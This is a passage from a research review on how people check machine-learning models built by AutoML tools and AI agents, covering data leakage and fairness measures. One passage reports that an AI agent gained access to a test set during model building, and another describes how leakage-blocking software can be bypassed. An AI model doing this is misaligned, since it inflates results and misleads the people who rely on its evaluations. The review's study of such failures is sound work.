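One data scientist, for example, checked an assistant's list of the five top-rated Nivea products. They began with the assistant's steps, then glanced at the original table and saw that more than five products had the top rating of 5, yet the assistant's list included products with lower ratings. To find out why, they traced the code through the intermediate tables and saw that the assistant had left out a separate brand called "Nivea Men". They caught the error by comparing the list with ratings in the original data that the assistant had not supplied.

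A program manager missed an error in a simpler task. The task was to count the items bought in November that customers had returned, and the person who needed the answer wanted the number of different products. The assistant added up the quantities instead, so three returned units of one product counted as three. The manager looked through the original data, then used the assistant's explanation and code to work out what the answer should be. The manager accepted the assistant's answer when it matched, but it was bound to match because both answers came from the procedure being checked.

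Reviewers of a generated model can make the same mistake. An analyst might read in an agent's summary that it tested on "held-out loans", and then find a set of held-out loans in the code. She has confirmed that the summary matches the code, but has not checked whether some of the borrowers also appear in the training data.

Gu and colleagues list the steps of every session in an appendix, but these lists do not support a detection rate.

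| | Analysis with an error | Correct analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 39 | 13 |
| Participant noticed a possible issue | 28 | 6 |
| No moment of noticing | 11 | 7 |

The 28 sessions in which participants noticed something cannot all be counted as detections, because "noticing" covers anything that might affect the result, whether or not it was the actual error. People also noticed something in almost half of the correct analyses. The last step in the list shows that the participant reached a verdict, but not which one. However, in 11 sessions with a wrong analysis, people who had just practised on a faulty example finished without the researchers seeing them notice any problem.

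The researchers mention that even experts are susceptible to automation bias, but they did not test for it. Their observations suggest a more ordinary difficulty, which is that some participants could not follow Python well enough to be sure of a step. Several of them translated the code into a language they knew, such as SQL. People with a background in finance or data work often began with a plan and an idea of how the numbers should look. Participants also tended to notice errors faster when the assistant had stated its assumptions, such as what a column called "2021" contained. An agent that records when each column gets its values could help a lender's analyst in the same way, provided she knows enough to recognize when the record is wrong.

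### Reviewing an agent's research

A more recent experiment is closer to checking a model-building agent. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that carries out long research projects, including building predictive models, and records every step. A separate "audit agent" can search that record, rerun an analysis and answer a scientist's questions about it.

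The researchers inserted errors and asked people to review the work. Some had only the paper and the code, and others could also use the audit agent. Those with the audit agent identified 14 times as many valid errors, and the findings they reported were nine times as likely to match an inserted error.

These ratios favor the audit agent. Because a proportion cannot exceed 100%, they also imply that the proportion for people with only the paper and the code was at most 11%. Some of these people's other findings may have been genuine problems that nobody had planted, and a paper with its code is a lot to read in one sitting. Even so, this is a poor result for the kind of review that most practitioners would consider thorough. Queen and colleagues developed the tool they were testing, so a comparison by outsiders would be more convincing.

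The system also produced a real fault during one project, when an agent gained access to the test set while developing a model. The researchers found this with the help of audit agents, went back to an earlier saved state, blocked the access and repeated the affected work. This shows that a person with a searchable record can find such a leak, but not how often people do.

### Leakage in a generated model

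None of these studies planted leakage between training and test data in a model built by AutoML or an agent and then measured how many professionals found it. The filled-in ages are the closest fault, but the researchers built those models themselves. Of the two studies of AI-written work, one had no predictive models, and the other compared reviewers with and without an assistant but did not report on leakage separately.

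Leakage is hard to find even for people who are looking for it. To test their detection program, Yang and colleagues labelled a set of notebooks by hand according to whether the code leaked, and later had to correct the labels of seven notebooks. They concluded that checking by hand is error-prone "even for experts". These researchers had advantages that a credit analyst with a results screen lacks, since they had defined the faults, knew that some of the notebooks contained them, and had nothing else to look for.

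The missing experiment would not have to be very large. Suppose 30% of practitioners who see a leaky model report the leak, and 10% of those who see a sound model report a leak that isn't there. With about 62 people in each group, or 124 in total, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. The 2024 experiment had almost as many, with 119 practitioners. Researchers would need several such groups to cover different faults, because people are likely to find reminder letters at the top of a chart far more often than duplicate rows.

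## Fairness checks: interviews, tool reviews and an experiment

A model without leakage can still treat one group of people worse than another. Checking for this requires comparing the model's errors between groups, usually defined by a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race or gender on which unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern. None of the 64 people in the three AutoML interview studies described making this comparison.

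### The equal-opportunity gap

The equal-opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the share of truly positive cases that the model marks as positive. For a lender, the positive cases here are creditworthy applicants, meaning those who would repay. Suppose a model approves 90 of 100 creditworthy applicants in group A and 38 of 50 in group B. The gap is

$$\frac{90}{100} - \frac{38}{50} = 0.90 - 0.76 = 0.14$$

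A creditworthy person in group B is therefore more than twice as likely to be turned down (24% against 10%).

Accuracy can hide this completely. Suppose group A also has 25 applicants who would default, of whom the model rejects 20, and group B has 50, all of whom it rejects. The model correctly classifies 110 of the 125 people in group A and 88 of the 100 in group B, or 88% in both. But five of the 15 errors in group A are loans to people who would default, while all 12 errors in group B are refusals of people who would have repaid.

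The gap is also a rough estimate because there are so few applicants. Its standard error is about 0.067, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.27. A real lender's estimate would also leave out creditworthy applicants it had turned away.

### Why dropping the column may not help

Removing the sensitive attribute from a model's inputs often fails to make the model fair, because other inputs act as proxies for that attribute. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness.

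Suppose the lender's model never sees which group an applicant belongs to, but does see the postcode. It approves 72% of creditworthy applicants from a few postcodes with many past defaults, and 92% of those from everywhere else. If 10% of group A's creditworthy applicants and 80% of group B's live in those few postcodes, the approval rates are

$$\text{A: } 0.1 \times 0.72 + 0.9 \times 0.92 = 0.90 \qquad \text{B: } 0.8 \times 0.72 + 0.2 \times 0.92 = 0.76$$

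The gap is still 0.14, although the model treats everyone in the same postcode alike.

Removing the attribute can even widen the gap. A short time in the current job may signal risk for most applicants but not for women who have just returned from parental leave. A model trained with the applicant's gender can learn this difference, at least roughly, while one trained without it will give lower scores to everyone with a short time in the job, including these women.

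### Measures that conflict

The equal-opportunity gap is one of several measures in common use. The table applies four of them to the 225 applicants above.

| Measure | What should be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Share of creditworthy applicants approved | 90% | 76% |
| Equalised odds | The same share, and also the share of future defaulters approved | 90% and 20% | 76% and 0% |
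| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants approved | 76% | 38% |
| Predictive parity | Share of approved applicants who repay | 95% | 100% |

No adjustment could make this model satisfy all four and remain useful, because 80% of group A is creditworthy but only 50% of group B is. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who will repay. It would have no equal-opportunity gap, but it would approve 80% of group A and 50% of group B. To reach demographic parity, the lender would have to approve people who will default or refuse people who would repay. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can Fairness be Automated?* that demographic parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups' true rates differ.

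Two of the other measures also conflict once a model makes mistakes. Suppose the lender achieves equalised odds, with the model approving 90% of creditworthy applicants and 20% of future defaulters in each group. In group A it approves 90 people who will repay and 5 who won't, so 95% of its approvals are sound. In group B it approves 45 and 10, so only 82% are. In general, the share of approved applicants who repay is

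$$\frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the share of the group that is creditworthy, $t$ the share of creditworthy applicants approved, and $f$ the share of future defaulters approved. If $t$ and $f$ are the same in both groups but $p$ is not, the results must differ, except when $f$ is zero or the model approves no creditworthy applicants. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, mention the best-known real case, the COMPAS software that estimates whether a US defendant will reoffend. Making its predictions equally reliable for Black and white defendants prevents its error rates from being equal.

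The choice between measures partly depends on how far the lender trusts its records. Equalised odds assumes the recorded outcomes are correct and requires the model to reproduce them equally well for each group. That makes sense if the records show who repaid, but much less if they show a manager's past decisions, because a model that copied a prejudiced manager exactly would have no gap between groups.

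### How practitioners choose groups, measures and data

Several groups of researchers have asked practitioners how they make these choices. None of the studies is about automatically generated models, and most of the participants worked on teams that built their own models. Many volunteered because they cared about fairness, so one would expect them to be the best at checking for it.

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) interviewed 35 practitioners at ten companies and surveyed 267 others for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*. Interviewees often did not know which groups to check. One said that people start with ethnicity and gender, but that for essay-grading software the division that matters may be between native and non-native speakers. Some teams met to imagine everything that could go wrong, but no team knows every culture its product will reach. A software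 engineer said that teams release the model and learn of problems "if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their team often found serious problems only after deployment, despite running user studies.

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2021) ran workshops where teams from three technology companies planned comparisons between groups and chose which groups to test. The whole study included 33 practitioners from ten teams. The teams named far more groups than they could test, so they set priorities based on how severe the harm would be, but also on how easily they could get data, whether a failure might go viral, and which markets mattered to the business. One participant suggested British English speakers because the team could quickly fix poor performance for them, although they are unlikely to be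 the group that a text prediction system serves worst.

Business interests also affected the choice of measure. A team working on fraud detection had to balance the interests of the people whose payments the model might wrongly flag, the companies that ran the payment platforms, and government auditors. Its technical manager said that "the customer defines what is the best metric", and the customer was the platform. Nobody had consulted the people who would have their payments blocked, although theirs is the interest that an equal-opportunity gap or a similar measure would protect.

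The third difficulty is that companies often do not record the demographic attributes they need. Privacy rules may forbid it. Of the survey respondents whom Holstein and colleagues asked, 70% said that tools for checking fairness without individual demographic data would be very or extremely useful. One hiring team tried to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but stopped because the guesses were unreliable and errors could have distorted the comparison they wanted to make. Some of the teams that Madaio and colleagues studied planned to ask their own coworkers for demographic data, which is legal and quick but yields a test set of people who work at technology companies.

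These accounts share the weakness of the AutoML interviews, since people may report doing more or less than they actually do. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, avoided this problem by watching eleven practitioners work. All had encountered fairness problems in their jobs, but none had used a fairness toolkit, a software library that calculates measures like those above and offers ways to reduce gaps. They built a model by hand to predict which Portuguese pupils needed tutoring, then tried two toolkits while thinking aloud.

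Nine of the eleven took it for granted that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven of those nine dealt with it by removing or ignoring such columns, which doesn't work if a neutral-looking column can stand in for one, as in the postcode example. None of the seven considered this possibility.

Participants took little more care in choosing fairness measures. Most copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to work out what a particular measure or choice of attribute would imply. Seven first set out to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to predicting a category because the toolkits supported that better. Spending an hour with an unfamiliar dataset differs from normal work, and participants said they would want to consult teachers or lawyers. But they also said they would look for a quick example to follow at work, and 14 of 24 respondents to an accompanying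 survey said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem.

Later work suggests that little has changed. Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries. Some participants at first confused fairness with accuracy, but later raised data quality and sensitive attributes. Their teams checked fairness inconsistently and often gave it lower priority than performance, deadlines and missing features.

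### What the tools offer

A credit analyst who has never heard of these measures depends on the AutoML tool to present them. In *Democratise with Care*, Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan (2023; not the co-author of the leakage survey) tested whether four tools did. He chose DataRobot, Dataiku, H2O Studio and RapidMiner Studio because people without training can use them. The paper describes them as open source, although DataRobot and Dataiku are commercial products. He used each tool to predict credit default from data on a Portuguese bank's customers, including their age and marital status, and looked for ten kinds of tool feature that might help a user build a fair model.

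All four tools ranked the inputs by importance, but none had a feature for building a model with fairness in mind. Only RapidMiner flagged sensitive columns, and only Dataiku calculated fairness measures, including demographic parity and equal opportunity. A user of any tool except Dataiku could therefore go from upload to deployment without seeing separate results for any group. No tool prompted users to state the model's purpose or listed the finished model's limitations.

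One researcher did this review with one dataset, and may have missed features that a company reserves for a more expensive edition. The review also shows only which features the tools offered. Dataiku's users might never open the fairness report, and RapidMiner's users might simply delete a flagged column.

Newer versions are somewhat better. In his doctoral thesis, *Designing for Ethical AI*, Narayanan (2025) lists DataRobot and Dataiku among the platforms that were adding tools for detecting bias. He also tested eight tools on hiring data, four with a graphical interface and four that require users to write code. A few gave visible warnings or showed measures such as equalised odds on a dashboard, but most did neither. Most also gave users no meaningful way to adjust fairness settings and little help in finding columns that stand in for a sensitive attribute. People who used the code libraries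 often had to calculate group differences themselves or install another package. So by late 2025, how much help analysts got with fairness depended on which tool their company had bought, and they could not assume that software that gave no warning had checked for bias.

When a language model writes the pipeline, the user can ask for fairness in plain words, but two papers from 2026 suggest that this is not enough. *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026) tested language models that wrote code for seven datasets on topics such as credit and employment. The datasets contained sensitive attributes, ordinary ones and deliberately irrelevant ones such as favourite colour. The models used sensitive attributes in 88.3% of the pipelines, compared with 58.7% when they wrote simple if-then rules for the same kind of decision. Pipelines remained more biased than the rules even when the prompt told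 the model to avoid such attributes. One reason may be that a pipeline can take in every column by default, while an if-then rule must name each one. Using a sensitive attribute does not prove that a model has a gap, for the reasons given above, but a reviewer should not assume that the agent considered whether to use it.

*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (2026) compares pipelines built by agents with hand-designed ones. In its preliminary results, the agents' pipelines varied widely and were consistently worse in both predictive quality and fairness, even though the prompts explicitly asked for fair outputs.

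### A warning and a chart

In *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026) tested what happens when a tool, unlike most, does show information about groups. They recruited participants online in the United States, who needed some college education but no experience with machine learning.

Participants had ten minutes (five, according to the paper's limitations section) to build a model that predicts mortgage approvals, using 10,000 real applications. They ticked the columns they wanted to use, which could include race, gender and ethnicity, picked one of three types of model and pressed a button to train it. They could repeat this as often as time allowed. The tool looked like AutoML software, but participants had to search for a model themselves.

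Half of the participants saw only accuracy and a second performance score. The other half also saw a warning if they ticked a sensitive attribute, which said that it "can potentially introduce bias into the model", but they could ignore it. After training, they also saw a chart of the share of actually approved applications that the model classified correctly in each group. The researchers calculated the equal-opportunity gap separately for race, gender and ethnicity and kept the largest.

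| Average per participant | Performance scores only | With warning and chart |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 17 | 17 |
| Sensitive attributes used, out of 3 | 2.35 | 1.12 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0.142 | 0.047 |
| Usability of the tool, out of 100 | 72.1 | 68.0 |
| Moral acceptability of own model, 1 to 7 | 3.60 | 3.05 |

The differences in the attributes and the gap are large and unlikely to be due to chance. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one without the additions would have the larger gap about 80% of the time. The differences in usability and acceptability could easily be due to chance. Li and Toxtli-Hernández interpret the lower acceptability score as a sign that people who see disparities become more cautious about their models, but 34 participants are too few to show this.

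The low figure of 1.12 is less impressive because the high one is partly a product of the instructions. The researchers told everyone to build the best-performing model, so the first group had no reason to leave out a column that might raise the score. The second group also got a hint that certain columns were undesirable, and participants who wanted to please the researchers would have unticked them without thinking about fairness. At a bank, the warning would add nothing if a professional already knew not to use race, and it might not be enough if their manager wanted the higher score.

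The experiment also can't show which addition worked. Before training, people read the warning about what to avoid, and afterwards they saw the chart of a result. If the warning alone had the effect, people learned to drop the column, as Deng's practitioners did. If the chart did, they may have compared several models and kept a fairer one, which is a much more useful habit. Two more groups, one with only the warning and one with only the chart, would have separated these explanations.

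Dropping the columns may have worked unusually well here. The other inputs the researchers mention are the type of dwelling and financial details such as income and loan size. They do not mention an address, so the model may have had fewer stand-ins for race than a bank's own data would provide.

The gap also has limits as a measure of fairness. The paper does not report how accurate the final models were or how often they approved applications that the real lender had refused. A model that approves everyone has a gap of zero, so a small gap might partly reflect a model that rejects few applications. The "truly approved" applications are those that a lender approved, whether or not the borrower repaid the loan. If the lenders turned down creditworthy minority applicants, a model could do the same and still have a small gap.

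Despite these limits, this is a rare experiment that tests what people build rather than what they say. It shows that a small change to the screen can change the model, but not that anyone recognised an unfair model. Participants saw the comparison already made in a chart, and nobody had to judge a finished model made by someone else.

### Building fairness into the search

Another approach is to leave less to the person at the screen. An AutoML search already compares hundreds of candidates by their loss, and it could compare them by their gap as well. In one version, the software looks for

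$$\min_{c} \; L(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(c) \le \varepsilon$$

where $c$ is a candidate, $L$ its validation loss, $G$ its gap between groups, and $\varepsilon$ the largest gap that the user will accept. In the other, the software sets no limit and returns every candidate that nobody could improve on one count without making it worse on the other.

Suppose the search finds these four candidates for the lender:

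| Candidate | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 7.8% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 8.0% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 8.6% | 0.02 |

With a limit of 0.05, the first version returns candidate 2. The second version returns candidates 1, 2 and 4, and drops 3 because candidate 2 is better on both measures. An ordinary search would return candidate 1, and the analyst would not learn that she could remove most of the gap by accepting 0.3 percentage points more error.

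That is the main argument for automation, and Weerts and colleagues, several of whom develop AutoML software, present it with some sympathy. A search can try far more combinations than a person, and it can apply the right evaluation procedure every time. In experiments they cite, ordinary algorithms tuned under a fairness constraint did at least as well as algorithms designed to be fair. They prefer the version of the search that returns several candidate models, because it shows people the trade-offs between them. The way Deng's participants worked also gives little reason to think that an unaided person would do better at this part of the job.

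But the formula is useful only after someone has decided what $G$ should measure, and Weerts and colleagues argue that software can't make that decision. Whether demographic parity is appropriate depends on why the groups differ, which the table of past loans doesn't show. If group B has more recorded defaults because the lender charged its members higher interest, equal approval rates may be a reasonable correction. But if its members default more because they have lower incomes, which the lender didn't cause, approving more of them might leave some with debts they can't repay.

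A fairness measure can also improve without helping anyone. The lender could close its gap of 0.14 by refusing another 14 creditworthy applicants in group A, so that it approves 76% in both groups. This would meet the software's constraint exactly, and nobody in group B would gain a loan. Weerts and colleagues think a search that also rewards accuracy is unlikely to select such an extreme solution, but they warn that milder versions are hard to notice.

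Choosing the groups takes the same kind of knowledge. A model may treat women and older applicants fairly on average but not older women, and dividing applicants into smaller groups leaves fewer people from whom to estimate each gap. Searching through many models can then make an unfair one look fair. Suppose all 400 of the lender's candidates have a true gap of 0.14, and the software estimates each gap from 150 creditworthy applicants, as in the first example. If the errors in these estimates were independent, about 35 candidates would appear to have a gap of 0.05 or less. The search would return the most accurate of those 35 as a fair model, but its gap on new applicants would still be 0.14. This is selection bias again, and the untouched test set that corrects for it has to contain enough people from each group.

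The best way to close a gap may be to change the data or the purpose of the system rather than the model. If the model does badly for group B because the lender has few records of such borrowers, more data would help more than any tuning. Weerts and colleagues also describe a city that uses machine learning to find fraudulent welfare claims. The city could instead have used it to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied, an option that no search over candidate models would produce.

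They conclude that "fairness cannot be automated", although software can help once people have made these decisions. The argument is convincing about what the decisions require, but it doesn't establish that people make them well. The teams in the workshops chose groups partly by convenience, and most practitioners in the toolkit study deleted a column and did nothing more. Weerts and colleagues recognise that a tool with a fairness setting could encourage this, because users may assume it has picked the right measure for them. They propose that tools should warn users when a group is too small for a reliable estimate, and deliberately slow them down when they have to make a choice. A lender's tool might, for example, block the search until the analyst has written down which groups she will compare and why being refused a loan would harm them.

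## Audits of code and published papers: leakage that passed review

Audits examine code and papers that people published for their own reasons, whereas participants in interviews and experiments know they are being studied. The largest audits have searched for leakage in GitHub notebooks and scientific papers. People wrote almost all of this material, so it is direct evidence of what human authors and reviewers overlook, but only indirect evidence about generated models.

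### A program that looks for leakage in code

Yang and colleagues collected 107,603 notebooks from GitHub projects created in September 2021. (A notebook is a document that combines code with its results and the author's comments.) They checked the notebooks with their detection program, which analyses code without running it.

The program follows each table of data from the line that loads it to the lines that train and score a model, and sorts the steps by how they treat rows. Some steps, such as dividing each loan amount by the applicant's income, use one row at a time, so no information passes between rows. Others, such as calculating a median or choosing the columns that best predict default, combine many rows. A third kind creates new rows from old ones, for example by copying the rows of the rare defaulters so that the model trains on more of them. If the copying happens before the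 data is split, the same loan can end up in both the training and the test data.

Next, the program works out which data belong to which model. It can recognise training by the functions involved, but programmers use the same functions to score a model on validation data and on test data. As a rule of thumb, the program therefore treats data as a test set if the notebook uses them for scoring only once, and as a validation set if it uses them repeatedly.

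The program then checks for three forms of leakage. In overlap leakage, every dataset used to score a model shares rows with its training data. In preprocessing leakage, a step that combines values from several rows carries information from the test data into the training data. In multi-test leakage, the notebook scores models repeatedly on the same data and has no separate data for a final test. Suppose an analyst rescales the income column using all 20,000 loans, splits the table into training and test sets, compares two models on the test set and reports the better score. The program would flag both preprocessing and multi-test leakage.

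One of the researchers measured the program's accuracy by labelling 100 randomly chosen notebooks by hand, consulting a second researcher wherever the labels and the program disagreed. The program could process 94 of the notebooks, which contained 59 leaks, counting each form of leakage at most once per notebook. It found 40 of them and raised one false alarm. Its warnings are therefore very reliable, but it misses about a third of the leaks, and perhaps more, because the count excludes any leak that both the researcher and the program overlooked. The overall accuracy of 92.9% is less informative, because a program that never gave a warning would have reached 79%.

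| Notebooks | Number | Any leakage | Preprocessing | Overlap | Multi-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 107,603 | 29.6% | 12.3% | 6.5% | 18.5% |
| Assignments | 7,576 | 33.0% | 13.9% | 7.4% | 22.0% |
| Popular (10 or more stars from users) | 920 | 20.9% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 15.9% |
| Tutorials | 1,157 | 16.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 11.3% |

The program flagged 29.6% of all notebooks, which is probably too low, since the researchers found leakage in 40 of the 100 they labelled by hand. About a third of the notebooks trained no model, so the share among the rest must be higher, perhaps around 45%.

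### Exercises and harmless leaks

Many public notebooks may be homework or practice whose models nobody will ever use, which is a good reason to lower the estimate. Yang and colleagues identified assignments by searching for the words "homework" and "assignment", which surely missed many exercises. But the estimate should not be dismissed, because the program also flagged about a fifth of the popular notebooks and a sixth of the tutorials, which were written to teach others.

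The figures are still a poor guide to code inside a bank, because colleagues may review that code and the final test may happen outside the notebook. Yang and colleagues had heard of several cases at large technology companies in which research teams accidentally evaluated models on their training data, but these secondhand reports don't show how often this happens.

A stronger objection is that many of these leaks hardly change the score. When the researchers corrected some notebooks, accuracy often changed only marginally. Rescaling was among the most common sources of preprocessing leakage, and both Sharma and Roth found its effect negligible. The percentages in the table imply that between 5% and 11% of all notebooks had only preprocessing leakage. Some leaks lower the score. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, a study of predictions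 from brain scans, adjusting for background variables across training and test data together reduced the correlation between predicted and actual values by 0.02 to 0.09.

Multi-test leakage may also be mild. Flagged notebooks scored models on the same data in 4.4 places on average. Picking the best of four equally good, independent models on 1,000 test cases would add about 1.3 points to an accuracy of 80%, and less if the models were similar. Overlap is more serious. For 8% of the trained models, every evaluation in the notebook used data that overlapped with the training data.

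The audit is better evidence that people break the rules of evaluation than that their scores are far off. On average, 293 lines of code separated a leaky preprocessing step from the training step that used its result. People may miss the leakage because they would have to remember what happened to the table several screens earlier.

### Errors in published research

Scientific papers usually go through more checks than notebooks. Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed reports by researchers who had found errors in their own fields. The 2023 version of the survey covered 22 reports from 17 fields, with 294 affected papers. By May 2024, the list on Kapoor and Narayanan's project website had grown to 41 reports, 30 fields and 648 papers, and Roth still cited that count in 2026.

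Kapoor and Narayanan present their number as a lower bound because different fields have different names for the same errors, which made a systematic search difficult. Most of the reports were also based on the papers without their code, which may contain further errors. But individual entries can be too high. Their 2022 preprint listed all 62 papers in a radiology review as affected, while the website now lists 16.

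The total can't be converted into an error rate, because about half of the reports do not state how many papers the researchers examined. In the 20 that do, the website's figures add up to 560 affected papers out of 1,014, or 55%. This share does not apply to machine learning research in general, because people tend to investigate where they suspect trouble, and Kapoor and Narayanan looked only for reports that had found errors. The share in individual reviews ranges from 15% in one of neuroimaging to 100% in two others, and one review of legal research accounts for 156 of the 560 affected papers.

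These errors got past the authors and, in most cases, peer reviewers. Reviewers may have missed them mainly because journals often don't ask for code or data, rather than because they read carelessly. Errors weren't always corrected quickly after publication either. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage.

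Results inflated by leakage can also distort later research that relies on them. Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, re-examined a 2024 meta-analysis of models that predict whether a treatment for depression will work. At least 20 of the studies based on brain scans (45%) and five of those based on clinical data (38%) appeared to have chosen their inputs using the test cases. In the original meta-analysis, the odds of a positive prediction from a brain scan were about 12.6 times as high for patients who responded to treatment as for those who did not. Without the suspect studies, the ratio fell to 7.5. For clinical data, it fell from 5.1 to 3.7. The ratio was still higher for brain scans, but the difference was smaller and less certain.

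### The civil war papers

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analysed papers on predicting civil war, a field where complex models seemed to far outperform logistic regression. Their search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, used a test set, and shared all their code and data. They checked the code as well as the text of those 12.

Four of the 12 papers had leakage, and they were the same four that claimed an advantage for complex models. All four appeared in leading journals. One used proxies for civil war as inputs, one filled in missing values in the training and test data together, and two misused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, the complex models' lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01.

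Missing values mattered here, although filling them in with a median made almost no difference in Sharma's experiment. A median is the same for every row, whereas more elaborate methods estimate a missing value from the other columns in its row. If those columns include the outcome, the filled-in value can reveal it. A reviewer who has learned that this type of leakage is harmless would be wrong in such a case.

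The re-analysis also found that nine of the 12 papers compared models without any significance test or estimate of uncertainty, an evaluation flaw unrelated to leakage. One paper reported an AUC of 0.85 from test data with only 11 outbreaks of civil war. Kapoor and Narayanan put the plausible range at 0.66 to 0.95, and the paper's model was not significantly better than the alternatives.

### What carries over to generated models

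AutoML software should prevent some of these errors, such as training on the test set after typing the wrong variable name, because it sets aside test data automatically. A well-designed tool also repeats the preprocessing within each fold. In Kapoor and Narayanan's list, 17 of the 41 reports mention only errors of this sort, such as having no test set or using all the data to choose inputs. The other 24 mention at least one problem in the data or the choice of test cases, such as inputs recorded after the event being predicted or several rows from the same patient. AutoML does little about these problems unless a person recognises them.

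Model-building agents write code much like that in the notebooks and can make the same mistakes. Roth argues that a language model will compare classifiers on the test set because most of its training examples do so. Yang and colleagues' results make this plausible, since 35% of the models in the notebooks they studied had no independent test. But Roth offers no measurements of generated code, and the notebooks date from 2021, before people used such agents.

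Authors overlooked leaks in code they had written themselves, and a reviewer who approves an agent's code knows it less well, so may miss more. But the reviewer also has less reason to want a high score and may look harder. The audits cannot show which effect is stronger, because they include only the leaks that survived, and nobody knows how many others the authors found and removed before publishing.

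### Checklists

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors fill in a "model info sheet" with 21 questions. Authors would use it to justify their claims that the test data stayed separate, that every input is legitimate, and that the test cases represent the population the paper is about. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on a longer checklist, *reforms* (2023), which has 32 questions.

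Checklists can cover every type of leakage, including those that require knowing how the data were produced. A lender's analyst who has to explain why the number of reminder letters is a legitimate input might call the collections department. But she might also write that it is a well-known sign of risk, and a reviewer without access to the data could not prove her wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that false answers can give false assurance. They found their info sheet would have exposed the errors in all four civil war papers, but they had designed the sheet and already knew the errors.

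The letter by van de Mortel and van Wingen does not show that checklists failed to keep leaked results out of meta-analyses, although Roth cites it as evidence that they did. Van de Mortel and van Wingen recommend checklists for future meta-analyses and do not say whether anyone had completed one for the leaky studies. *reforms* dates from 2023, so most studies in a 2024 meta-analysis were probably done too early to use it. Leaked results have clearly passed ordinary peer review, but it is unknown how many would pass a carefully completed checklist.

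### Warnings in the editor

Two plug-ins make Yang and colleagues' program available inside code editors. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for PyCharm, and *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts it for notebooks in Visual Studio Code. Both plug-ins highlight suspicious lines and offer corrections, and the newer one can also pass the problem to an AI assistant.

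These plug-ins look for the same three forms of leakage as the original program. AlOmar and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts people's yearly salary using their monthly salary as one of the inputs. The plug-ins cannot detect this leakage because they treat the monthly salary column like any other.

The automatic corrections also need checking. For multi-test leakage, the newer plug-in inserts a placeholder for the analyst to load fresh test data. If she loads the loans she has already used, the warning may disappear while the leak remains, because the program has trouble recognising data from a separate file. In an example from Truong and colleagues, the corrected code prepares the new test data but then scores the model on the unprepared version.

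There is little evidence on whether the plug-ins help people. Eight volunteers tried the first version after an hour's tutorial on leakage, and three students tried the second. Most were satisfied, but neither research team compared how many leaks people found with and without the plug-in, or retested the program's accuracy. For someone who has to approve an agent's code, a scan that takes a few seconds and rarely gives false alarms is still worth running. A clean result is weaker evidence than a warning, because the program misses a third of the leaks it is designed to find.

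### Software that refuses to run leaky steps

Roth's *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* goes further and proposes software that blocks leaky operations. The function that splits the data records a digital fingerprint of each part. The training function rejects the test set and any data without a recorded fingerprint. An analyst can score models on the validation set as often as she likes, but can use the test set only once. If she tries to score a second model on it, she gets an error message.

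This prevents most of the leakage that Yang and colleagues' program detects, before anyone has seen an inflated score. But the software can't detect where a column came from. If the analyst adds default rates by postcode before the split, or the table already contains the number of reminder letters, every check passes. The software can also split by date or by borrower, but the analyst has to know that she needs such a split.

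The protection is also easy to bypass. Restarting the program clears its record of which test sets the analyst has used. Splitting the loans again with a different random seed produces a test set that counts as new, even though she has already worked with the same loans. A single setting turns off all the checks. An agent that starts a new session for every request would lose the record each time, and one that can write any code might not use the software at all. Roth, who develops and distributes the software, says that nobody has tested whether it reduces errors in practice, and suggests an experiment with 25 students in each group.

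The record of an older safeguard is a reason for some caution. Common machine learning libraries have long offered "pipeline" objects that calculate preprocessing values, such as a median, from the training data only and apply them to both the training and test data. Only 5.5% of Yang and colleagues' notebooks used them, and 18.1% of those still had preprocessing leakage, often because some steps were outside the pipeline.

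Organisations can also prevent leakage by withholding the test data from whoever builds the model, as Yang and colleagues recommend for outsourced work. A lender could give a contractor, or an agent, only the training loans and score the finished model itself. Then it doesn't matter how the model's code handles the split. The lender still has to choose suitable test loans, remove information recorded after the lending decision, and avoid repeatedly reporting scores back, which would turn the test set into a validation set.

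### Warnings in AutoML tools

An AutoML tool that warns about leakage usually has little information beyond the uploaded table. It can count duplicate rows and flag a column that predicts the outcome almost perfectly. If it reacts only to a correlation of about 99.99%, as one of Xin and colleagues' interviewees said, it will miss the lender's column of collection calls. A lower threshold would flag that column, but it would also do so when the calls are a legitimate input, as in predicting which borrowers in arrears will catch up. The column contains the same numbers in both cases, and only the date of the prediction differs.

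A more useful warning might prompt the analyst to check when staff fill in the column. She could do that without training in statistics, though she might have to ask a colleague. None of the audits measured how many leaks such product warnings catch or whether users act on them.

### Leakage inside an AutoML tool

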